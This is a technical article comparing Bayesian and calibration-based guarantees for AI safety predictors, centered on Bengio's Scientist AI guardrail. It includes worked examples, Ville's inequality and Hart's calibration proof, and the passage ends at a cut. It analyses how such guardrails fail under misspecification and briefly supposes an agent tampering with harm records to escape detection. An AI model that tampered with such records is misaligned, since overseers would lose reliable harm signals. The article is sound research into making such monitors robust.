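# Calibration guarantees for predictors that do not assume realizability

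## What is realizability, and why would a safety-critical predictor depend on it?

A predictor, such as a weather service or a bank's program for estimating whether a borrower will repay, assigns probabilities or sets of possible answers to questions. Mathematicians have proved two broad kinds of guarantee about how far such predictions can be trusted. Bayesian inference starts with a set of hypotheses about how the data arise, and its strongest guarantees hold when one of those hypotheses is true. Calibration and several related methods do not require that condition. They guarantee certain regularities in the predictor's record, but less about any single answer.

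The difference matters for AI safety because of computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal to build an approximately Bayesian predictor and use it to veto dangerous actions by other AI systems. How well the veto works depends partly on whether any of the predictor's hypotheses is true.

### Bayesian inference with a coin

A theory is one complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the data arise. It fixes a probability for every possible run of observations. A Bayesian gives each theory a *prior* probability before seeing any data. The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability it assigned to the data that then turned up. Multiplying prior by likelihood for each theory, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the *posterior*. For a theory $H$ and data $D$:

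$$P(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,P(D \mid H)$$

To predict the next observation, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Suppose a gambler considers two theories of a coin, that it is fair and that it is loaded to land heads 80% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of one half. Ten tosses then produce eight heads. The likelihood of this result is $0.5^{10}$, about 0.00098, under the fair-coin theory and $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, about 0.0067, under the loaded-coin theory. The posterior probability that the coin is loaded is therefore about 0.87, and the gambler's probability for another head is 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.76.

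Realizability is the assumption that the true data-generating process is among the theories with positive prior probability. It holds for the gambler if the coin's real rate of heads is 50% or 80%. If the rate is 65%, no theory under consideration is true, which statisticians call misspecification. The gambler's calculations don't reveal this, because the posterior only compares the theories with one another and can strongly favor one that fits badly. After 1,000 tosses with 650 heads, the posterior odds favor the fair-coin theory by about four million to one. The gambler, almost certain that the coin is fair, will keep giving heads a probability of 50% even though it comes up 65% of the time.

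A true theory rules this out, and the reason takes one line. Let $w$ be the prior probability of the true theory, $P_0$ the prior as a whole and $P^*$ the true distribution. The prior averages over all the theories, so it gives any event $A$ at least $w$ times the event's true probability. Rearranged:

$$P^*(A) \le \frac{P_0(A)}{w}$$

If $w$ is one in a thousand, an event to which the prior gives one chance in a billion has a true probability of at most one in a million. A Bayesian is certain in advance that its predictions about any fixed question will converge as data accumulate. If one of its theories is true, they are also certain to converge in reality. For the 65% coin, no fixed factor limits how far the true probability of a run can exceed the probability under the gambler's prior. A typical run of 1,000 tosses is about $10^{20}$ times more probable in reality than under that prior,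 and the ratio keeps growing with more tosses.

### The Scientist AI design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the observed data, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability, and its inference machine takes a question with its context and returns a probability. The prior favors short theories, halving a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of description. Nobody can enumerate all the theories and average over them, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate that average.

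The reason to use a Bayesian average is caution. Ordinary training can settle on any one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If only one of two equally good explanations implies that an action is harmful, a network may by chance rely entirely on the other. A Bayesian average includes both, so its estimate still accounts for the possible harm.

That estimate feeds a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when its predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. When another AI proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would violate some plausible reading of the safety rules. The predictor is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that nobody trains or selects it for the effects its answers have on the world. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, compared it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

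*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later gave a more formal version. It treats most training text as a record that somebody made a claim, and treats only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs as facts. The predictor can therefore learn that a flat-earth society made a claim without learning that the claim is true. The training objective reaches zero only when the predictor's answers equal the posterior's, and no part of training may reward a predictor for the consequences of deploying it. Under a slightly changed guardrail rule, the system withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by a set amount compared with staying silent. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 5% raises the log-odds by about 1.65.

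Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that researchers at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, are still building this system and that one intended use is guarding other AI systems. Bengio founded a separate organization, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the work, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

### What the design asks of its theories

The 2026 paper explicitly requires realizability. Bengio and colleagues call a causal model correct if conditioning the prior on it gives exactly the true distribution, and they require the class to contain at least one correct model. They defend this requirement on the grounds that the class is enormous. Its theories may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so it includes every known scientific model. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an earlier blog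 post by Bengio, makes a similar argument, and its proposed bound on the risk of harm depends on the correct hypothesis being in the set.

The requirement is stronger than the defense. The true distribution in the 2026 paper covers every statement in the predictor's language, including statements about the predictor's own future answers, and it also covers which observations find their way into the dataset. Known scientific models are approximations with limited domains. Being able to write all of them down makes it plausible that the class contains some very good theories, which is a weaker claim than that it contains an exactly correct one. (Bengio's blog post wavers on this point too: it describes the "correct" hypothesis as possibly just the best that a human could conceive.)

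The central theorem of the 2026 paper would hold even if realizability failed, because its proof does not use that assumption. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, given that dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar training loss and that training does not favor them much. But it counts a predictor as dangerous when deploying it raises the odds of harm too far *according to the posterior*. Bengio and colleagues write that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and they treat whether it accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question. A network that matched the gambler's posterior perfectly would be honest in their sense but would still give the wrong probability for every toss of the 65% coin. Getting from "safe according to the posterior" to "safe" therefore depends on realizability, along with enough informative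 data.

### Why a predictor smaller than its world should expect to be wrong

The predictor runs on a computer, which is a small part of the world the predictor has to predict. A complete theory of that world covers the computer, the people who read the predictor's answers and all the other machines. If a theory had to list these things in detail, it would not fit on the computer.

The true theory of the world might be a set of laws that fits on a page rather than a list, and then even a small machine could store it. Using the theory could still take too much computation. Bengio and colleagues illustrated this in 2025 with the game of Go, whose nine rules take about a page of code, while perfect play is beyond any feasible computation. To weigh a theory, a Bayesian predictor needs its likelihood, so it has to work out what the theory implied about the data. For an exact theory of the whole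 world, this could require far more simulation than the machine has resources for. If the theory also covers the predictor's answers, the simulation has to include the predictor running that same simulation. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a predictor's being part of the world creates modeling difficulties, and deals with some of them by treating each released answer as a value set from outside.

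Limited computation also affects which theories a predictor favors. According to the 2025 proposal, a network that cannot carry out the calculations a theory requires will tend to underestimate that theory's likelihood, and its approximate posterior will shift toward theories that require less computation. For example, it will favor chemistry over the equations of quantum physics for large molecules, and biology over chemistry for organisms. This is sensible, and human scientists do the same. But a true theory can then have positive prior probability and still get almost no weight in the network's approximate posterior, which for practical purposes is misspecification.

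The predictor also has to find the theory. The same proposal compares training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where you can't be sure you have found every peak unless you visit every spot. Bengio calls missing hypotheses the "really serious danger" for this kind of system, because they can lead to confidently wrong predictions about harm. A network that samples theories from its own estimates will almost never sample one that it wrongly considers very unlikely, so the error tends to stay hidden. Besides more exploratory sampling, Bengio suggests having the AI consider every theory in the human literature, so that it could miss only what humans have also missed. That would be a real improvement, but it would help least with hazards nobody has thought of, and a guardrail for very capable systems would have to catch some of those.

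These arguments make realizability a poor assumption to base safety on, though they don't prove it false for every possible design. They are also a reason to look at guarantees that don't require it.

### Guarantees about the record

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability $p$ happen in a fraction $p$ of cases. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and an 80% chance on another 100. With perfect calibration, it would rain on 30 days in the first group and 80 in the second. If it rains on 36 and 74, each count is off by six. The calibration error is the sum of these absolute gaps over all the forecast values used, which here is 12 days, or an average of 0.06 per day.

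One can check this without assuming anything about how weather works. The gambler also fails the check, saying 50% on every toss while heads come up 65% of the time, for an average calibration error close to 0.15. Someone with no theory who just announced the share of heads so far would soon say something near 65% and do better.

A Bayesian guarantee holds only if one of these theories is true, in which case the predictions will approach what the true theory implies. It can cover individual questions, including those whose answers nobody will ever observe. A calibration guarantee in its purest form has no such condition. Whatever sequence of outcomes occurs, the average calibration error will be small after enough rounds. But this guarantee covers only the long-run record, so the predictor can still give a bad answer on the next case.

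Four families of methods offer guarantees of this second sort, or close to it.

- **Online calibration** picks forecasts round by round so that the average calibration error shrinks even against an adaptive adversary, an opponent who chooses each outcome knowing all past forecasts and outcomes but not the current forecast.
- **Multicalibration** demands calibration at once within every group of a chosen collection, where a group is a set of cases picked out by a function of the context and sometimes of the forecast.
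- **Outcome indistinguishability** requires that no test in a chosen class, called a distinguisher, can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the forecasts.
- **Conformal prediction** turns any predictor's outputs into sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, in its basic form on the assumption of exchangeability, meaning that the data would be equally probable in any order.

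### The two-context example

A small artificial case allows a fair comparison between these methods and Bayesian inference. A guardrail reviews a stream of proposed actions and blocks any whose predicted probability of harm is above 0.05. Most actions are ordinary and nearly harmless. A few are unusual, and half of those do harm.

| Context | Share of cases | Probability of harm | Expected harms per 10,000 cases | Correct decision |
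|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.01 | 95 | Allow |
| Unusual | 5% | 0.5 | 250 | Block |
| All cases | 100% | 0.0345 | 345 | |

The overall probability of harm is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345, which is below the threshold. Unusual cases make up 5% of actions but account for 72% of the harm. A guardrail with the true probabilities would block all the unusual cases and nothing else.

The Bayesian predictor in the example has only two theories: every action has a 0.01 chance of causing harm, or every action has a 0.20 chance. The predictor can see whether a case is ordinary or unusual, but neither theory uses this distinction, and neither has the overall rate right. Both are false, so realizability fails. With the 0.01 theory alone, the guardrail would allow every action, and with the 0.20 theory alone, it would block every action. The predictor averages the two theories' probabilities,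 weighted by its posterior, and its estimate crosses the threshold when the posterior probability of the 0.20 theory passes about 21%. Whatever the posterior, ordinary and unusual actions get the same decision. The example also assumes that somebody always learns afterwards whether an action was harmful, or would have been if the guardrail had allowed it, which is seldom true of real guardrails.

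## What can Bayesian inference still promise when no theory is true?

A guardrail needs an upper limit on the risk of a single action, and a Bayesian predictor can provide that limit if one of its theories is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit. The short proof shows where the true theory is used and what fails without it.

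### A bound on harm when one theory is true

Suppose several theories fit the data and one of them is correct, but we don't know which. A majority vote among the theories on whether an action is harmful could be wrong, because the correct theory might be in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm is safe, because the correct theory's estimate can't be higher. But a Bayesian predictor has a vast number of theories, and some absurd one will predict disaster from almost any action. The predictor therefore has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the correct one.

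The first step is to show that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far. Let $\pi_t$ be that probability after $t$ observations, and let $W_t = 1/\pi_t$. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies $\pi_t$ by $P^*(z)/\bar P(z)$, where $P^*(z)$ is the probability of $z$ under the true theory and $\bar P(z)$ is the posterior-weighted average over all theories. It therefore multiplies $W_t$ by the inverse. Averaging over the observations that could come next, with their true probabilities, gives

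$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] = \sum_{z} P^*(z)\, W_t\, \frac{\bar P(z)}{P^*(z)} = W_t \sum_{z} \bar P(z) \le W_t$$

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. The true probabilities cancel, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most one.

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, a buyer could wait for that moment, sell, and profit on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative supermartingale has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior is such a supermartingale, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If the gambler's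 coin really is loaded, there is at least a 99% chance the posterior for the loaded-coin theory never drops below 0.005, however long the tossing goes on. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters when an agent's own actions affect what it sees next.

The second step defines the set of plausible theories. Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. That combined figure can't exceed one, so the rule keeps every theory whose posterior is $\alpha$ or more. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior on the truth, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as it does, for every context $x$,

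$$P^*(\text{harm} \mid x) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P_i(\text{harm} \mid x)$$

This guarantee covers individual actions, including new kinds. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because the condition depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody can identify. If $\delta$ is 1% and the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00001. Scientist AI's prior halves with each extra bit of description, so a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, would have a prior near $10^{-30}$ and need an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-32}$. The plausible set could then be enormous, and some of its theories would probably predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

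If the true theory has zero prior probability, no value of $\alpha$ works, because $\alpha$ would have to be below zero. Setting $\alpha$ to zero keeps every theory the predictor has, but the true one is not among them. The highest harm probability in a set of theories is guaranteed to bound the true probability only when the true theory is in the set. In the two-context example, the more cautious theory gives every action a 0.20 chance of harm, but the real chance for unusual actions is 0.5. The same list of open problems includes whether bounds built on partial explanations could remove the need for one theory that models everything correctly.

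A related gap concerns what counts as harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, another predicts when somebody *records* harm, and the two agree on everything else. While the recording works, no data can separate them. If the recording fails, the data follow the second theory, and the posterior tends to fall for the first, which is the one the designers care about. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt at tampering, but the proof gives no such assurance after a failure.

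### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried several guardrails in a small game where realizability holds by construction. The game is a bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. This one has ten arms, each with a random list of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's reward is the number of those features it has, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a limit set near the best arm's average reward, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so an agent that pursues reward also risks causing harm.

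The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates them as rewards come in. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the results cover 10,000 episodes. The guardrails differ in how they estimate the probability of an explosion.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true theory (a cheat, for comparison) | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
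| Posterior average | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than the cheat |
| Maximum over the plausible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Blocks almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
| Maximum over the plausible set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Maximum over the plausible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely blocks anything, so frequent deaths |
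| Theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability | About as conservative as the plausible set with $\alpha$ near 0 |

The last guardrail comes from a simpler bound that assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution. With such data, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so any theory with a larger product of posterior and harm probability must give a higher probability of harm than the true theory does. The bandit's data don't meet this assumption, since the agent's choices change as it learns.

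Even the cheating guardrail did badly at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has about a 93% chance of dying.

For a 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the proof guarantees nothing. The agent could do very little when $\alpha$ was small enough for the bound to hold, so its useful work came at values with no guarantee. At these larger values, the estimates still exceeded the true risk much more often than the proof required, but they were usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least.

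### The closest false theory

Without a true theory, the posterior can still settle down. Where it settles depends on relative entropy, a measure of how far a theory is from the truth:

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_i) = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\!\left[\ln \frac{P^*(z)}{P_i(z)}\right]$$

This is the average, over real observations, of the log of the ratio of the true probability to the theory's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

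If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and one of finitely many theories has the smallest relative entropy from that distribution, the posterior concentrates on that theory, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains. With each observation, the log posterior odds in favor of the closer of two theories grow on average by the difference between their relative entropies, so the closest theory eventually takes nearly all the weight. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to infinite classes of theories under extra conditions.

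If two theories tie for closest to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories with opposite biases, say 80% heads and 80% tails. Each head multiplies the odds for the first theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 1,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 30, so the odds favor the leading theory by around $10^{18}$ to one. The lead keeps changing forever, so the posterior keeps moving from near certainty in one false theory to near certainty in the other.

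The two-context example has no tie. Harm follows 3.45% of all actions, so the 0.01 theory gains on the 0.20 theory, per case, by

$$0.0345 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.20} + 0.9655 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.80} \approx 0.102 \text{ nats}$$

After 1,000 typical cases the lead is about 102 nats, or odds of roughly $10^{44}$ to one. At that rate, the average estimate of a predictor that started with equal priors falls below the guardrail's threshold of 0.05 after about 13 cases. From then on the guardrail allows every action, including the unusual ones with a true risk of 0.5.

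The data can favor the dangerous 0.01 theory because ordinary cases outnumber unusual ones 19 to 1. The 0.20 theory is better by about 1.39 nats per unusual case, while the 0.01 theory is better by only 0.18 nats per ordinary case. Unusual cases would have to make up nearly 12% of the total before the data favored the more cautious theory. Relative entropy is an average over the whole stream, so a theory can do well on it and still be unsafe for a guardrail, which has to evaluate each action separately.

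The plausible-set guardrail only delays the problem. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, the 0.20 theory drops out of the set after about 135 cases, and the supposed upper limit on harm is then 0.01 for every action.

### A log-loss guarantee for any sequence

A second promise survives misspecification, and it doesn't even require independent observations. Log loss charges a predictor $-\ln p$ whenever something happens to which it gave probability $p$. A Bayesian's total log loss on any sequence is at most that of its best theory, plus a constant:

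$$L_{\text{Bayes}} \le L_i + \ln\frac{1}{w_i} \quad \text{for every theory } i \text{ with prior } w_i$$

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) includes a three-line proof that the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds that of any theory $i$ by at most $-\ln w_i$, where $w_i$ is the theory's prior probability. The Bayesian's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum of the theories' probabilities, so it is at least $w_i$ times the probability under theory $i$. Taking $-\ln$ of both sides gives the bound. With two theories and equal priors, the extra loss is at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, however long the sequence.

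This guarantee is only relative to the available theories. Over a typical run of 1,000 cases in the two-context example, the 0.01 theory loses about 169 nats, and the Bayesian predictor loses at most 0.7 more. A predictor with the true probabilities would lose about 88. The gap of 81 nats comes entirely from the 50 or so unusual cases, because 0.01 is exactly right for all the others. The guardrail still allows about 25 harmful actions, even though the bound holds throughout.

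The rarer a context is, the less an error there adds to the total log loss. Giving a probability of 0.01 to an event whose true probability is 0.5 adds an average of 1.6 nats each time. If the context turns up once in a million cases, that is 1.6 nats out of a total of about 56,000 over those cases. Training a network to reduce its average log loss would do very little to correct such an error, even if the one case were a catastrophe.

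### When the posterior misses the closest theory

With infinitely many theories, the posterior can fail to converge even to the closest one. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that giving prior weight to the neighborhood of the closest theory doesn't guarantee convergence without further assumptions.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can fail at an everyday task, fitting a curve to noisy points. In their example, the true curve was a flat line at zero. For about half the points, $x$ was random and $y$ was zero plus noise. The other half lay exactly at $(0,0)$, with no noise. The theories were curves of varying complexity, all with the false assumption that every point has the same amount of noise.

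The flat line was among the theories, had substantial prior weight, and was the closest to the truth in relative entropy. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. The exact points caused this, even though they look like the easiest possible data. Without them, standard Bayesian inference did very well. In further tests with a single large but finite model, Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but needed far more data than a correct model would have.

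Grünwald and van Ommen trace this to the fact that a mixture of theories can have lower log loss than the best theory in it, because the mixture may not resemble any of its parts. For a fair coin, an equal mixture of "80% heads" and "80% tails" gives exactly 50%, which beats both. In the curve-fitting task, the mixture achieved unusually good log loss by combining distributions that were individually far from the truth, and the resulting curve had a large squared error. So the log-loss guarantee held while the predictions a user would care about got worse. Log loss also doesn't directly measure the quality of a guardrail's decisions.

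Their repair is to weaken the effect of the data. The generalized posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(H \mid D) \propto P(H)\,P(D \mid H)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At 0.4, a hundred observations count as much as forty normally would. The right value depends on the unknown truth, and choosing it with Bayesian methods didn't work in their tests. Their SafeBayes method chooses it based on how well the posterior predicts successive data points. In one version of the task, it chose about 0.4 and removed most of the error. SafeBayes did much better than standard Bayesian inference when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

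This evidence is experimental, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that a similar failure can occur in a more artificial problem. Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to determine how often it happens with real data. Misspecification can cause trouble even when the posterior finds the closest theory. A Bayesian can report a range that has, say, a 95% posterior probability of containing some quantity. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that, under misspecification, such ranges can contain the right value at a rate arbitrarily far from the stated probability.

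A lower learning rate would do little to help the two-context guardrail. With $\eta$ at 0.4, the 0.01 theory gains 0.041 nats per case instead of 0.102, so the guardrail starts allowing everything after about 32 cases instead of 13. Lowering the rate slows the shift in weight between theories, but it can't make either theory distinguish an unusual action from an ordinary one.

### Certain of being calibrated

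Calibration would be useful even in a Bayesian predictor whose theories are false. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian, meaning one whose forecasts all follow from a single probability distribution, expects to be well calibrated, which can sound like a guarantee of calibration. Under the forecaster's own distribution, the gap between each outcome and its forecast averages zero, given everything known when the forecast was made. The forecaster therefore assigns probability one to the average gap tending to zero over a long run.

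But that probability comes from the forecaster's own prior. The gambler with the 65% coin was certain of being calibrated, but will be off by about 0.15 forever. The predictor in the two-context example also assigned probability 1 to being calibrated, but it settles on a 1% probability of harm while harm follows 3.45% of actions. Dawid considered the theorem destructive for the theory of coherence because it doesn't allow a coherent forecaster to admit that long-run miscalibration is possible. Dawid's later *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it means that something is wrong, but passing it proves little, since a forecaster who says 50% every day passes in a place where it rains exactly every other day.

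Oakes (1985) showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. Belot (2013) goes further in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*. He uses topology, which can compare the sizes of infinite sets without assigning them probabilities. In this topological sense, any given forecasting system is calibrated only on rare sequences and fails on typical ones, yet a Bayesian gives these failures probability zero. In a companion argument about learning in general, Belot (2013) says that Bayesians who are open-minded in a certain sense fail to converge to the truth on typical sequences, although they assign probability one to success.

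Replies have narrowed this second argument. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) notes that it has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events must sum to the probability that one of them happens. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problem in which convergence is topologically typical, and complex ones in which it isn't.

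Topological typicality is also a strange standard for real forecasting. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the running share of heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, which real coins don't do. Belot's result is therefore weak evidence about how often forecasters fail in practice. But the objection to relying on Dawid's theorem doesn't depend on topology, because anyone who doubts the predictor's theories has the same reason to doubt a probability of one derived from them.

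### Caution relative to the posterior

The 2026 Scientist AI paper defines both danger and its main accuracy condition relative to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor epistemically cautious if it rarely gives a probability near 0 or 1 when the posterior probability is not also near that end. For a chosen level $\rho$, they count a failure when the predictor's probability is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 and the posterior probability is more than $\rho$ away from the same end. With $\rho$ at 0.1, an estimated harm probability of 0.04 is a failure if the posterior probability is 0.15.

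They prove that the share of questions on which the predictor fails in this way shrinks to zero as training continues. The proof is brief because it assumes most of the result, namely that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior's for all but a vanishing share of questions. They acknowledge that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers after any finite amount of training. They compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested.

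In the two-context example, a network that copied the settled posterior would pass this test at every level $\rho$ but would assign unusual actions a 0.01 probability of harm instead of 0.5.

The paper also relies on a condition called guardrail adequacy. Under this condition, if training succeeded completely and the predictor matched the posterior, deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm over the whole deployment by no more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues assume this and say that it doesn't follow from the guardrail's rule, which considers one answer at a time. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds by 0.05 and the effects added up, the total would be 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 150. Anyone building a real system would have to check or assume the condition for the particular harm and deployment.

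Even that check would use the posterior's own estimate of harm, so a misspecified posterior could pass it while the system causes harm. Comparing the forecasts with what happened would expose the error. In the two-context example, the settled posterior implies about 10 harms per 1,000 cases, but about 35 would occur.

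## How can forecasts be calibrated against an adversary?

After every round, a forecaster can compare its past forecasts with the outcomes and use the comparison to choose the next forecast. With the right rule, the forecasts will be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes, even though the forecaster has no theory of how the outcomes arise.

### The forecasting game

A forecaster and an adversary play a game of $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the forecaster announces a probability $p_t$ for some event, such as rain. At the same time, the adversary picks the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each then sees the other's choice, so an adaptive adversary can use the whole history. An oblivious adversary is weaker because it must choose the outcomes without seeing any forecasts.

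As a formula, the calibration error after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{CalErr}(T) = \sum_{p} \big|\, m(p) - p\, n(p) \,\big|$$

where $n(p)$ is the number of rounds with forecast $p$, and $m(p)$ is the number of those rounds in which the event happened. The forecaster wants this total to grow more slowly than $T$, because the average error per round then shrinks toward zero.

A forecasting strategy that works against the worst possible adversary also works for the weather or any other real process, however irregular, as long as the outcomes don't depend on the current forecast.

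### Why a fixed rule fails

A deterministic forecaster computes each forecast from the history by a fixed rule, so an adversary who knows the rule can predict the forecast. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer describe Dawid's 1985 adversary, who makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise.

After a forecast $p$ below 0.5 the event always happens, so the gap for that value is $(1-p)\,n(p)$, which is more than half of $n(p)$. After a forecast of 0.5 or above it never happens, so the gap is $p\,n(p)$, which is at least half of $n(p)$. Adding up the gaps for all forecast values gives a calibration error of at least $T/2$, or 0.5 per round, however long the game lasts.

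The adversary in Oakes's proof sets the probability of each outcome instead of the outcome itself. For example, when the forecast is 30%, the adversary makes rain 80% likely. Any function that maps each forecast to a probability other than that forecast works, because the long-run frequency of rain on days with a given forecast then differs from the forecast.

Such a function has to jump somewhere, because a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself always leaves at least one value unchanged, and a forecaster who knew the function could announce that value and be right. Both adversaries therefore need to know exactly which side of a cutoff the forecast is on. A forecaster can hide this by randomizing. The alternative is to use a measure of error that doesn't change abruptly at a cutoff.

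### How randomizing helps

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a randomizing forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever outcomes occur. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that they had circulated the result in 1991 and that several journals rejected it without review, on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

Suppose that it has rained three more times than predicted on days with a forecast of 0.49, and three fewer times than predicted on days with a forecast of 0.51. An adversary who knows the next forecast can make it rain if the forecast is 0.49 and keep it dry if the forecast is 0.51. Either way, the gap between the actual and predicted number of rainy days at that forecast grows by 0.51.

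The forecaster can toss a fair coin to choose between the two values. If it rains, there is a 50% chance that the gap at 0.49 grows by 0.51 and a 50% chance that the gap at 0.51 shrinks by 0.49, so the total grows by only 0.01 on average. The average is the same on a dry day, so the adversary has no good choice. The remaining growth comes from the distance between the two forecast values.

A finer grid of forecast values would reduce that error. But for the same number of days, it would also leave fewer days at each value, so chance would have more effect on the record.

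### Hart's proof

In 1995 Hart found a short proof that makes this trade-off exact. It uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games with finitely many strategies in which players may randomize. If a player has, for every strategy of the opponent, some reply that guarantees a certain average score, then by this theorem the player also has a single randomized strategy that guarantees that score against *all* of them.

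Reasoning of this form is usually invalid. For example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't mean that one person is the mother of all children. The reasoning can also fail in games if the players can't randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. The first player can win by replying to the second player's choice, but no fixed choice wins against both heads and tails. A deterministic forecaster facing Dawid's adversary has much the same problem.

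The forecasting game is finite if the forecaster uses only a fixed grid of values. Hart can therefore use the theorem to solve an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy but not how its coin tosses will land.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals, and use only their midpoints as forecasts.
2. In each round, work out the probability of rain from the adversary's strategy and the history, and announce the nearest midpoint. Rounding changes the probability by at most $1/(2m)$, so it adds at most $T/(2m)$ to the calibration error.
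3. Allow for chance. Over $n$ rounds at one forecast value, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}$. The sum over all $m$ values is greatest when the forecaster uses them equally often, and it then comes to $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{mT}$.

Together these steps give

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CalErr}(T)] \le \frac{T}{2m} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{mT}$$

The first term, from rounding, falls as the grid gets finer, while the second, from chance, rises. They are equal when $m = T^{1/3}$, which gives a total of $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the grid has 100 values, and rounding and chance each contribute 5,000 to a total error of 10,000, an average of 0.01 per round. By the minimax theorem, some randomized strategy achieves the same bound without knowing anything about the adversary.

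This figure has no hidden constants, which is rare in this field. But it is an average over the forecaster's random choices, so the error in a particular run can be larger. The proof also shows that a strategy exists without constructing one. Other researchers have constructed strategies with error of order $T^{2/3}$. One approach uses Blackwell's approachability theorem, which covers games where a player must control many payoffs at once. In this case, each forecast value has one payoff, and Zhang (2026) explains in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* that the approach leads to the same balance between $T/m$ and $\sqrt{mT}$.

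### Why the standard measure jumps

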